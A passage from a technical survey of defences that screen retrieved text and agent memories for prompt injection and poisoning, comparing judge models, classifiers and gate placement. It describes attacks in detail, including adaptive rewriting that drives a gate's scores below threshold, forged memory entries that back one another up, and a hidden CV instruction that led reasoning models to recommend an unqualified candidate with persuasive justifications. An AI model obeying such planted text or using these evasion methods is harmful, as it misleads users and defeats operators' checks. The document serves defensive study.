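| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.00 | 647 ms | $0.147 |

The 8-billion-parameter judge was slower, more expensive and much less accurate than Kev, which has half as many parameters. A small general-purpose model is therefore a poor substitute for one trained for this kind of decision. The two larger judges were more accurate than Kev but cost about ten times as much.

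With the partial defences in place, the 70-billion-parameter judge reduced the ASR to 0.4%, compared with 5.7% for Kev. But it also dropped 18.3% of the hard negatives, compared with Kev's 2.2%. Some of this difference comes from how strict each gate was. Lowering Kev's threshold to 0.35 cut its ASR to 2.9% but raised its FPR to 27.4%, and the judge still did better on both measures.

Moving the threshold to make the larger judges more lenient would change few decisions, because they gave scores of exactly 0 or 1 in at least 95% of cases. Ghadamyari and Habibi conclude that a generative model is the wrong tool for a decision that should be cheap and adjustable. That may be right for a search assistant that reads thousands of pages, but an operator whose agent can send money might accept the extra cost and false alarms for a tenfold reduction in successful attacks.

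The judge's 18.3% may not hold for real manuals. The hard negatives came from only eight templates, so a judge that consistently misclassified one or two of them could easily reach that figure. The judge rarely dropped ordinary forum pages. Without an attack, it removed 22% of the retrieved passages, but 98% of these were pages the researchers had planted to outrank the genuine threads.

Hostile text also seems to have affected the judge's output. The 70-billion-parameter model repeated the attacker's marker word in 146 of its 1,529 replies about attack pages, even though it was supposed to return only scores. It may have been quoting the word rather than obeying the attacker's instruction.

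Kev generates no reasoning, and the three judges gave no reasons for their scores. The experiment is therefore good evidence for judging passages by their meaning, but not for having a model write out its reasoning first. The closest test of written reasoning is still Shi and colleagues' comparison of Qwen3 models, in which reasoning helped a mid-sized model but made little difference to the largest.

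### Reworded instructions

Judging meaning should outperform word matching most when an attacker rewords an instruction. To test this, Ghadamyari and Habibi made four altered versions of every instruction.

| Change to the instruction | ASR, no gate or cleaning | ASR, partial defences | ASR, with Kev added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 3.4% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| Claim of false authority | 3.3% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
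| Wording that appeared to suit the model's own prompt | 7.2% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| Disguised characters | 16.6% | 8.0% | 2.5% |

The average ASR fell from 2.9% to 1.7% with Kev, but all of this improvement came from the disguised characters. Kev made no clear difference to the three versions in ordinary language. Llama-3.1-8B ignored most of the reworded instructions even without Kev, so the test can't show how well Kev would recognise a subtle instruction that a more capable model would follow.

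The researchers also let an attacker adapt to the gate. Llama-3.3-70B rewrote the instructions on 200 pages up to eight times each, and received Kev's score and the final answer after every attempt. It got every page's score below 0.35, so Kev no longer flagged any of them as containing instructions. But only 3.5% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 6.5% for the original instructions against the same defences.

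Ghadamyari and Habibi's explanation is that an instruction stops working when it no longer addresses the AI. This seems right for the 8-billion-parameter model they attacked. But the attacker got past the gate's main question every time, and the attacks then failed mostly because the answering model didn't obey them. With the partial defences alone, 6.5% of the rewritten attacks succeeded, compared with 3.5% when the gate was added. That difference is only six attacks, so it may be due to chance or to the gate's separate question about misleading pages.

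### Clickbait without instructions

The same gate did very well against machine-written clickbait, as long as it ran early enough. Kev gave the clickbait a median score of 0.92 for being filler or misleading, and only 1.2% of the genuine passages scored above 0.7.

The table shows the share of correct answers, with Kev dropping anything that scored above 0.5.

| When Kev checked the passages | One third clickbait | Two thirds clickbait |
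|---|---|---|
| Never | 44% | 28% |
| After the retriever had chosen the top ten | 78% | 23% |
| Before the retriever ranked the pool | 84% | 83% |

Accuracy with no clickbait was 84%, so filtering the whole pool recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. Filtering only the top ten was slightly worse than no filter when two thirds of the pool was clickbait. Kev correctly removed the bad passages, but this left the model with less than one passage on average to answer from.

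This experiment compared Kev with an unfiltered system, not with the partial defences. Sanitisation and normalisation would have had nothing to remove from the clickbait, but a simple style classifier might also have done well, because a single model wrote all of it.

### False answers that look like facts

A gate that screens for signs of manipulation may pass a false passage that doesn't look engineered. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, tested a language model and two simpler checks on this problem.

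They planted five passages for each of 100 questions. Every passage contained some text to help it rank highly and a false answer in the style of an encyclopedia. The retriever returned 50 passages, and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered from whatever was left after filtering. The three checks worked as follows:

- **Clustering** represented the passages with a different embedding model from the retriever's, sorted them into three groups by meaning and kept the largest group.
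- **The overlap check** compared the first 20 tokens of each passage with the question and removed any passage that repeated too much of it.
- **The language model** answered the question from its own knowledge, summarised what each passage claimed and judged whether the two agreed. A program removed the passage only if it strongly contradicted the model's answer and showed no sign of a genuine update.

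One of the overlap check's measures is Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens that two texts share divided by the number of different tokens in both together. If *A* is the set of tokens in the question and *B* is the set in the passage's opening:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The check removed passages that scored above 0.8. It also looked for shared sequences of two or three tokens.

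The table shows the ASR on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. In the "repeated question" attack, the planted passage opened with the user's question, either copied exactly or lightly reworded. In the "optimised text" attack, the attacker used the retriever's internal workings to find an opening that would make the passage rank highly.

| Checks | Repeated question | Optimised text |
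|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | about 74% |
| Clustering | 33% | 57% |
| Overlap check | 4% | about 71% |
| Language model | 68% | about 71% |
| Clustering and overlap check | 3% | 53% |
| Clustering and language model | 11% | 28% |
| All three | 9% | 28% |

The language model alone gave no measurable protection against either attack, while the overlap check nearly eliminated the simpler one. Perhaps the model detected only some of the five planted passages, and the rest were enough to corrupt the answer. That would also explain why the model helped after clustering had removed some of the passages.

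Adding the language model to the other two checks raised the simpler attack's success rate from 3% to 9%. On questions that required facts from several documents, it rose from 12% to 31%. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute this to the model wrongly removing genuine passages, which would leave the planted ones with more influence.

The result changed when the attacker paraphrased the question at the start of each planted passage. The overlap check then removed almost nothing. Adding the language model to the other two checks lowered the attack success rate from 32% to 15% and raised correct answers from 43% to 61%, but took an extra 16 to 19 seconds per question. TrustRAG, which can also use a language model to check consistency, performed about as well on a smaller set of 30 questions.

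So the simple check was better when the attack had a recognisable form, and the language model became useful once that form was gone. This fits *Self-Study Reconsidered*, where a keyword filter beat a language model on attacks with largely fixed wording.

The language model in this system, GPT-3.5 Turbo, relies on having learned the answer in training. When the researchers asked it about ten events too recent to be in its training data, it gave no judgement on any of the passages. It therefore removed no genuine passages, but it also gave no protection on questions about recent events, which most need retrieval. GPT-3.5 Turbo is old, and a newer model would have learned more facts and might judge contradictions better.

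### A "Reasoning Guard" made of patterns

One defence for agents' memories includes a component called the Reasoning Guard, and the defence's test results at first seem to support reasoning strongly. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) studies forged entries in an agent's record of its past decisions. The entries claim that the agent has already carried out a safety check. For example, an agent that imports patient records may skip validation because a forged entry lists it as done.

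Their defence, SENTINEL, has five layers. The first four are a keyword filter, labels for the source of each entry, a minimum level of trust for that source, and a second list of patterns. The fifth is the Reasoning Guard. The researchers removed one layer at a time and ran 50 trials of each version with GPT-4o-mini.

| Version of SENTINEL | ASR |
|---|---|
| All five layers | 0% |
| Without any one of the first four | 0% |
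| Without the Reasoning Guard | 100% |
| Reasoning Guard only | 0% |

Despite its name, the Reasoning Guard doesn't use a language model. It looks for five signs of forgery in entries that resemble records of reasoning. One sign, for example, is a claim of more past runs than the memory actually contains. Each sign *s* gets a score from 0 to 1, and the guard rejects an entry if the average is above 0.5:

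*F* = 0.2 ( *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ + *s*₄ + *s*₅ )

An entry therefore has to show at least three of the signs. The guard wrongly rejected none of 326 genuine entries, but the researchers took its list of suspicious phrases from their own attack templates. The guard gave no significant protection against a paraphrased attack that took account of the patterns; it is a more elaborate keyword filter, with the same weakness against new wordings.

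Karamchandani and colleagues also tested a rival defence, A-MemGuard, which looks for entries that disagree with the rest of the memory. All 50 attacks on the medical agent succeeded, even when a language model made the comparison. The attacker had added many forged entries that supported one another, so they no longer stood out. Agreement with other entries is weak evidence that an entry is genuine if the same person may have forged the others as well.

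The researchers suggest having a language model check whether each entry's claim is true, but they haven't tested this. The check could be much easier if the agent kept a secure log of its actions, because the model could look for the validation step there. Without a log, the model could judge the claim only from the entry's wording.

### Following a written policy

A reasoning-based gate should be able to follow rules that suit a particular task. *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (Bossi, Saccani and colleagues, 2026) describes DarkBot, a system of language models that joins discussions on hacking forums to gather information about cyber threats. DarkBot needed such a gate to let through conversations about malware and stolen passwords while excluding drugs, weapons and sexual content.

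One test compared DarkBot's gate with Llama Guard 3 on 470 dark-web texts, 200 of them about hacking. In DarkBot, one model first describes what a thread is about. A general-purpose reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, then decides whether to admit it, using written rules about what to exclude and what counts as useful.

With its standard categories, Llama Guard blocked far more of the hacking texts than DarkBot did. One of those categories covers non-violent crime, so Llama Guard treated discussions of hacking much like discussions of drug dealing or fraud. The researchers then added a category for cyber-threat information and admitted only the texts that Llama Guard placed in it. This let through many more of the hacking texts, but also many more of the texts that DarkBot was supposed to exclude.

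The comparison favours DarkBot in two ways. Its prompt listed the forbidden subjects, whereas the new Llama Guard category described only what to admit. DarkBot also used two models of about 30 billion parameters each, while Llama Guard had 8 billion. The result shows that a general safety model can be a poor fit for an unusual task, but it doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of clearer rules and larger models.

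With a different prompt, Qwen3-32B checked the replies DarkBot received for attempts to manipulate the bot. It detected 92.8% of 845 jailbreak prompts. These came from public collections of chat jailbreaks, not from the forums, so real attempts may be harder to spot.

When Seo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 screen new memory records for one-sided content, it caught 82.1% of the 7,000 planted records and wrongly flagged 5.6% of 1,000 neutral comments.

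### Can a reasoning model safely read unscreened text?

An operator might skip the gate and let a reasoning model read everything if that model can recognise injections. *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (Wirth, 2026) describes the usual argument for this, which is that a model that works through a problem step by step has a chance to detect an injected command and reject it before answering.

*Cordon-MAS* (2026) argues that a model may remark that a passage looks suspicious and still endorse it in its answer, which the paper calls the "monitoring-control gap". It proposes that no model that can write the final answer should see untrusted text in its original wording. Other models would read the documents and pass on only the claims they contain, so even an excellent reasoning model would have to write the answer from second-hand claims.

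Wirth tested the argument for reasoning by comparing two versions of Qwen3-30B, one standard and one trained to reason before answering. Each model had to recommend one of three candidates for a data-science job. The best candidate had a doctorate and the right technical skills. The worst had a business degree and had worked only as a supermarket cashier. With honest CVs, both models chose the best candidate.

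Wirth then hid an instruction in the cashier's CV to recommend him. Both models recommended him but gave different justifications. The standard model invented technical experience, which a recruiter could easily have checked against the CV. The reasoning model argued that he would fit in well because he was a native German speaker and the job was in Mannheim. This was harder to disprove because it relied on a fact and a subjective judgement.

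In a third experiment, the hidden text also instructed the models to present particular weaknesses, including a mediocre degree grade, as strengths. The standard model left out the grade, which was the least plausible part of the instruction. The reasoning model followed this part too, but revealed the manipulation by writing that the candidate's basic skills had been "reframed as" something more impressive.

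Wirth presents this as a qualitative case study, with one family of models and one invented job, so it can't show how often either model would fail. The models were asked to choose a candidate, not to look for injections, so the results also don't show how well they would perform as gates. But the results are a clear counterexample to the idea that reasoning makes a model safe to expose to any text. The reasoning model's notes included an explicit plan to make the cashier look good and the others look bad. A separate monitor that read those notes might have caught the problem, even though the final recommendation looked convincing.

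A larger answering model isn't necessarily safer either. When Ghadamyari and Habibi replaced the 8-billion-parameter answering model with Llama-3.3-70B, the ASR rose from 27.9% to 57.4%. The same 70B model had recognised attacks almost perfectly as a judge, when that was its only task, but it followed more than half of them when its task was to answer a question. This is further evidence for separating the two tasks, even when the same model does both.

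Llama-3.3-70B dates from 2024, and newer models may resist open commands much better. However, text without commands still affected GPT-5.5, a more recent model. In tests by Seo and colleagues, 41.8% of its answers with a clean memory took the side that an attacker would later promote. After the malicious add-on saved the planted opinions to its memory, this rose to 91.0%. Six smaller models averaged 97.9%, so the stronger model resisted only slightly better.

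GPT-5.5's resistance also depended on the task. When it summarised emails about celebrity rumours, a planted opinion in favour of the rumour affected a third of the summaries. When it drafted emails for a user who hadn't expressed a view, at least 93% of the drafts leaned towards the planted opinion. Unlike the summaries, the drafts had no source text to follow, so the model took an opinion from its memory.

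## What does gating cost, and where should each check be placed?

The main drawback of a gate is usually that it blocks harmless text, because harmless passages vastly outnumber attacks. Fast checks belong early because they can run on all the retrieved text. Slower checks are most useful just before text enters long-term memory or influences an action that is hard to undo.

### A thousand false alarms for ninety attacks

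Suppose 100,000 passages include 100 attacks, and a gate catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless passages. It catches 90 attacks, misses 10, and flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless passages. Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged passages, or 8.3%, are attacks.

This percentage is the gate's precision. If π is the share of passages that are attacks, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the FPR:

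precision = *d*π / ( *d*π + *f*(1 − π) )

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through the same case for defences that screen calls and other interactions. All three rows assume 100,000 items and a 90% detection rate.

| Share of attacks | FPR | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47.4% |

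If attacks are ten times rarer, the false positive rate must be about ten times lower to keep the same precision. Even the 0.1% attack rate in this example is over a hundred times the rate Khodayari and colleagues found on the open web.

AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are. A detector can rank attacks well and still block too many legitimate prompts, so *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) evaluates ranking and blocking separately.

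Two trained injection classifiers in *PIDS-Bench* had F1 scores above 98% on ordinary test data, but their precision would fall as injections became rarer. Their precision was 89.3% and 81.3% with nine harmless texts for every injection, and would be 7.0% and 3.8% with 999.

Replacing the classifier with a language model doesn't remove the problem. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a study of hidden intentions in models' outputs, reports that the precision of language-model judges collapsed when only 5% of cases contained a hidden intention.

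### Dropping, quarantining and reviewing

Low precision matters less if a program drops flagged passages than if a person has to read them. In the example, automatic dropping loses 1% of the harmless text. If a search assistant retrieves five harmless passages, the filter has about a 5% chance of dropping at least one, and the assistant can often replace it with the next result.

An agent often can't replace a document that a gate drops, such as a customer's bank record, so even a low false-positive rate can block many tasks. In tests by Liu, ProtectAI v1 flagged 3.5% of harmless AgentDojo outputs, which would have blocked 12.4% of the tasks. Those tasks needed only three or four outputs each on average. A deep-research agent reads far more text for one report, so there are many more chances for a false alarm.

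The 1% loss may also be concentrated in a few subjects. The better of the two *PIDS-Bench* classifiers wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless text but 38% of harmless text that resembled an attack. Such a classifier could remove a large part of an index of security guides.

Quarantine avoids an irreversible mistake but creates a queue for human review. If a reviewer needs a minute for each of the 1,089 alarms, the queue takes 18 hours, or 12 minutes for each attack found. Reviewers may also become careless when 11 of every 12 alarms are false. A genuine recall notice for the washing machine, if quarantined, stays unavailable until someone reviews it.

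Khodayari and colleagues reduced this work by grouping matches with the same phrase, surrounding text and position in the page, so they could label many copies at once. An operator could do the same with a notice that appears on every page of a site, but not with a thousand different forum posts.

#### Lowering the false-positive rate

Operators can measure false positives without collecting any attacks, by running the detector on harmless text from their own system and counting what it flags. In Liu's tests, detectors' false positive rates on one agent benchmark were a fairly good guide to their false positive rates on the other, but detection rates did not carry over in the same way.

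The layout or labeling of the text sometimes causes false alarms. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's records, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and its detection rate at the default threshold barely changed. Another detector, Sheltron, flagged 85.6% of harmless tool outputs in τ-bench when they had a generic label, and 4.4% when they were labeled as tool outputs.

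Training a classifier on hard negatives can reduce false positives on similar text but barely reduce them elsewhere. *PIDS-Bench* added 419 harmless texts about security to the training data. The better classifier's false positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on test examples written in a similar way, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on harmless prompts from public collections. An operator who tested only on the similar examples would wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

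### Which text should the slow check read?

Suppose a keyword filter catches 40% of attacks, and a reasoning-based gate catches 95% of the attacks it reads. If the reasoner reads only what the filter has flagged and makes the final decision, the system catches 38%:

0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38

If the filter blocks everything it flags and the reasoner reads the rest, the system catches 97%:

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.97

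Both calculations assume the reasoner's detection rate is the same for attacks the filter flags and attacks it passes. Attacks without familiar phrases may be harder for the reasoner to detect too. If it caught 60% of those, the second arrangement would catch 76% overall.

The 95% is also optimistic for a small model. Liu gave two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the user's request and one tool output at a time. With thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate, they caught between 54% and 78% of the injections in the two agent benchmarks.

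To compare the costs, suppose that the filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless text and the reasoner 1%. With 100 attacks among 100,000 passages, the results would be:

| Arrangement | Passages the reasoner reads | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoner reads only flagged text | 540 | 38 | 5 |
| Reasoner reads everything the filter passes | 99,460 | 97 | 1,494 |
| Reasoner reads everything, with no filter | 100,000 | 95 | 999 |

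At the price Ghadamyari and Habibi paid for their 70-billion-parameter judge, 540 readings would cost about eight cents and 99,460 about $15.

Adding the filter in front of the reasoner catches only two more attacks and adds 495 false alarms. It also saves very little reading, because the filter flags so few passages. The filter is still worth having if its patterns are specific enough to flag almost no harmless text, or if the reasoner is weak.

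The five false alarms in the top row are probably an underestimate, because the tutorials and news stories that a keyword filter flags can also mislead a reasoner. If the reasoner wrongly blocked 20% of them, there would be 100 false alarms.

Sending only flagged text to the reasoner works well for researchers who want a reliable set of real injections and can accept missing many others. Google reported an "overwhelming number of false positive detections" in its scan of the web. According to SecurityWeek, it searched for known patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove the false matches. This approach is unsuitable for protecting an agent, because attacks that the filter misses never reach the reasoner.

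#### CuratorKIT's toxicity gate

A more gradual version of this arrangement is part of CuratorKIT, an open-source library for preparing training data. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) designed its toxicity gate to call a language model only for unclear cases. Detoxify, the toxicity classifier, first scores each text on six kinds of toxicity, and the highest score decides what happens next:

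- Below 0.1, the gate admits the text without calling a language model.
- Above 0.5, it rejects the text, also without a call.
- In between, it can ask a language model for a second opinion.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend raising the lower threshold to 0.2 for medical, legal and social-science text, so that the gate sends fewer harmless passages about sensitive subjects to the model.

This saves money when the classifier's mistakes fall in the middle range, but it can't correct confident mistakes. A polite injection with a toxicity score of 0.02 gets through without the language model checking it. A court judgment that quotes racist threats might score 0.8, and the gate would reject it, also without that check.

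Injection classifiers can also be wrong with high confidence. When *PIDS-Bench* tested one on harmless text that resembled attacks, 63% of the scores were at or below 0.1 and 32% were at or above 0.9. Rechecking only the texts with scores in between would therefore cover about 5% of the texts and leave nearly all the false alarms in place.

An operator could reduce this weakness by also sending the language model a random sample of the text that scored low or high. The sample would show how often the classifier was confidently wrong, though it would not stop many attacks.

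CuratorKIT makes its mistakes easier to find by saving every rejected text with the reason and the name of the check that rejected it. Its developers treat any silent deletion as a bug. A gate on retrieved text could keep the same kind of record.

### Before indexing, ranking and summarising

A gate before indexing checks each passage once, however many users later retrieve it, so an index of a million passages needs a million checks. A gate that reads five retrieved passages per query reaches the same total after 200,000 queries. Checking early therefore suits a busy service with a stable collection, while a small service would spend most of its checking budget on passages nobody retrieves.

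Early checking also keeps bad text out of anything the system derives from its documents, such as LightRAG's descriptions of entities. But an early check runs before the user asks a question, so it should remove only text that would be unacceptable for any task. The system also needs to recheck any page that changes.

A gate between retrieval and ranking can use the question to judge passages, but has to check more passages per query. Ghadamyari and Habibi screened up to 30 candidates to fill ten places, or about three checks for each passage delivered. When two thirds of the pool was clickbait, this gave 83% accuracy, compared with 23% when the gate checked only the top ten. If a gate checks 30 candidates per query instead of five, checking the whole index in advance would take fewer checks overall after about 33,000 queries instead of 200,000.

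The gate should check the original text before an agent summarises it for its memory. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, redacting toxic messages before summarising worked far better than cleaning the summaries, although summaries are shorter and so take less compute to check.

Ghadamyari and Habibi recommend keeping the sanitiser but running the gate on the raw page, since hidden text is evidence of an attack. A second, lightweight check on the cleaned text would cover any instruction that only becomes readable after normalisation.

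### Four gates around a shared memory

A note can become more dangerous after an agent saves it. Suppose several agents work for a repair service, and one of them saves a forum's praise for a company as a private note. If that agent later copies the note to a shared memory, every other agent may repeat the praise without having read the forum.

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE-Guard*, placed a gate at each step of this process:

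1. **Writing.** When an agent saves a note, the gate can reject it, quarantine it, add a warning that it is unverified, or allow it.
2. **Retrieval.** When an agent searches its memory, the gate blocks risky notes. It ranks the rest by relevance, past usefulness, trust and risk.
3. **Promotion.** Before a private note enters the shared memory, the gate applies its strictest limit on risk.
4. **Reuse.** Before another agent reads a shared note, the gate checks that the note is still active and that this agent may use it.

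The gates don't use a language model. They calculate a risk score from eight signals:

*r* = Σ *w*(*k*) *r*(*k*)

Each signal *r*(*k*) has a value from 0 to 1, and the weights *w*(*k*) add up to 1. The note's source and its history of being passed between agents have a combined weight of 0.44. Other signals include instructions in the text and claims that someone has already validated it. The retrieval gate blocks notes that score 0.48 or higher, and the promotion gate blocks those that score 0.34 or higher. A note that scores 0.40 can therefore remain in one agent's memory but can't spread to the others.

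The system also learns from results. After each task, it updates the usefulness *u* of every note the agents used, with *R* equal to 1 for success and −1 for failure:

*u*(new) = 0.8 *u* + 0.2 *R*

A note with a usefulness of 0.5 would fall to 0.2 after one failure. The penalty also applies to a good note if the agents used it alongside a bad one.

Xiong and colleagues compared the full system with simpler versions on a test adapted from AppWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate apps. The last column shows the share of honest agents' final outputs that failed after the agents retrieved a poisoned note.

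| Version | Successful tasks | Failures after retrieving poison |
|---|---|---|
| All four gates | 88.4% | 0.1% |
| Retrieval gate only | 65.0% | 21.6% |
| All four gates, without feedback on correctness | 67.7% | 16.3% |

The four gates did much better than the retrieval gate alone when both had feedback. But this feedback came from the benchmark's reference answers, which a real system wouldn't have. A repair service, for example, might find out days later that the machine still leaked, or never find out. Without feedback, the four gates did only slightly better than the retrieval gate did with it. Xiong and colleagues don't report results for the retrieval gate without feedback, so we can't tell from their test how much the extra gates would add in a system that rarely gets feedback.

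The promotion gate seems to be the most important of the four. On LongMemEval, a test of memory over long conversations, removing it lowered the share of successful tasks from 73.6% to 60.0%, a larger drop than removing any other gate caused. This makes sense, because promotion is the step at which one agent's mistake becomes available to all of them. It is probably also a good place for a slow reasoning-based gate or a human reviewer, since agents are likely to share far fewer notes than they read. Xiong and colleagues didn't test either of these there.

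When there was no attack, the gates lowered the share of successful tasks in three of ten combinations of model and benchmark, by about 1.5 percentage points each, and raised it in the other seven. Their protection against attacks varied much more. When the attacks came through tools and the agents ran on Gemma, the agents completed 33.3% of tasks with the four gates, compared with 60.5% with the injection classifier PIGuard. On LongMemEval, the success rate was 69.6% with the gates and PIGuard together, compared with 55.4% with PIGuard alone and 42.3% with the gates alone.

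These tests used attackers who didn't know about the gates. An attacker who did could word a note to avoid the fixed patterns, but would find it harder to change a correct record of the note's source.

### Limiting what admitted text can reach

Some attacks will pass every gate, so an operator can also limit what they can do afterwards. *Cordon-MAS* separates the model that writes the answer from the retrieved text. The work passes through four stages:

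1. An extractor reads the documents and turns each factual statement into a short record, such as "herb X – supports – sleep", with its source.
2. An auditor compares the records without reading the documents.
3. A gate decides whether the approved records are enough to answer the question.
4. A writer answers using only those records.

The extractor removes persuasive wording and most instructions, but a false claim can still become a neat record. The auditor therefore looks for claims that would strongly affect the answer but have little support from other sources:

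*R* = *I*(1 − *S*)

Here *I* measures how much the answer would change without the claim, and *S* is the share of related claims from other documents that agree with it. The auditor rejects any claim that scores above 0.65. A claim with *I* = 0.9 and *S* = 0.2 scores 0.72, so the auditor rejects it. With *S* = 0.5, it would score 0.45 and pass.

In tests on five collections, the separated system endorsed the planted claim in 2.1% of cases, compared with 27.5% for an ordinary RAG system. On two of the collections, instructing a single model to look for contradictions reduced the rate only from 34% to 24%, while no attacks on the separated system succeeded.

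#### What the separation costs

Users get fewer answers with gating. When there was no attack, *Cordon-MAS* answered 60% of questions, while the ordinary system answered all of them. The table shows the paper's averages as approximate results per 100 questions.

| System | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 53 | 47 | 0 |
| *Cordon-MAS* | 49 | 11 | 40 |

The system loses about four correct answers but avoids 36 wrong ones. That is a good trade for medical advice, where a wrong answer can cause harm, but less attractive for washing machine advice that the user can easily check. The system also takes 2.2 times as long and costs 2.8 times as much.

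Gating hurts performance most on questions that combine facts from several documents. On HotpotQA, the system answered only 40% of the questions. The extractor reads each document separately, so it can miss a conclusion that depends on two of them. The auditor's formula may also reject an honest source when no other source confirms its claim. For example, if only the manufacturer's page gives the right valve setting, that claim has a large influence but no support from other sources.

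An attacker can exploit the auditor's reliance on agreement between documents by planting several that support one another. In one test, 63.3% of these attacks got through the whole system. In another, five planted documents presented a falsehood as a recent correction. On a collection of scientific claims, 26% of these attacks succeeded, even though the auditor could also use the model's own knowledge.

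The main result may also be optimistic, because each collection had only about 50 questions and the attack success rate on the scientific claims varied from 2.0% to 26.5% between samples. The separation reliably keeps the documents' original wording from the writer, but it can't guarantee that the remaining claims are true.

### A place for each check

An assistant that searches the web, keeps notes and can spend money needs several checks. The following layout puts the checks that use the least compute where there is the most text.

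| Point | Check | Response to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| When a page arrives | Source, specific keyword patterns and hidden text | Clean or reject the page, and record why |
| Before indexing | Fast gate on the raw page and the cleaned text | Leave the passage out of the index |
| Before ranking | Fast gate for misleading pages, if the pool may be polluted | Drop the page and move the next one up |
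| Before saving a note | Reasoner that reads the original text | Quarantine the note |
| Before sharing a note | Strictest threshold, with a person for unclear cases | Keep the note private |
| Before a payment or message | Reasoner that knows the user's task | Pause and ask the user |

No study has tested this whole sequence. Few systems need all of it. For example, a search assistant without memory or tools can stop after ranking. Ghadamyari and Habibi advise setting a gate's threshold by the false positive rate the operator can tolerate, which will differ from row to row. Wrongly dropping one of 30 search results does little harm, so the gate before ranking can be strict.

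A check before an action can also tolerate more false alarms, because a single wrong action may do a lot of harm. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* points out that checking only high-value decisions can also improve precision, because attacks can make up a larger share of the items checked. Suppose only 2,000 of the 100,000 passages could influence a payment, but 50 of the 100 attacks are among them. The same gate would catch 45 attacks and raise about 20 false alarms, so about 70% of its alarms would be right. The other 50 attacks, such as covert advertisements, never reach this check, so the earlier gates have to catch them.
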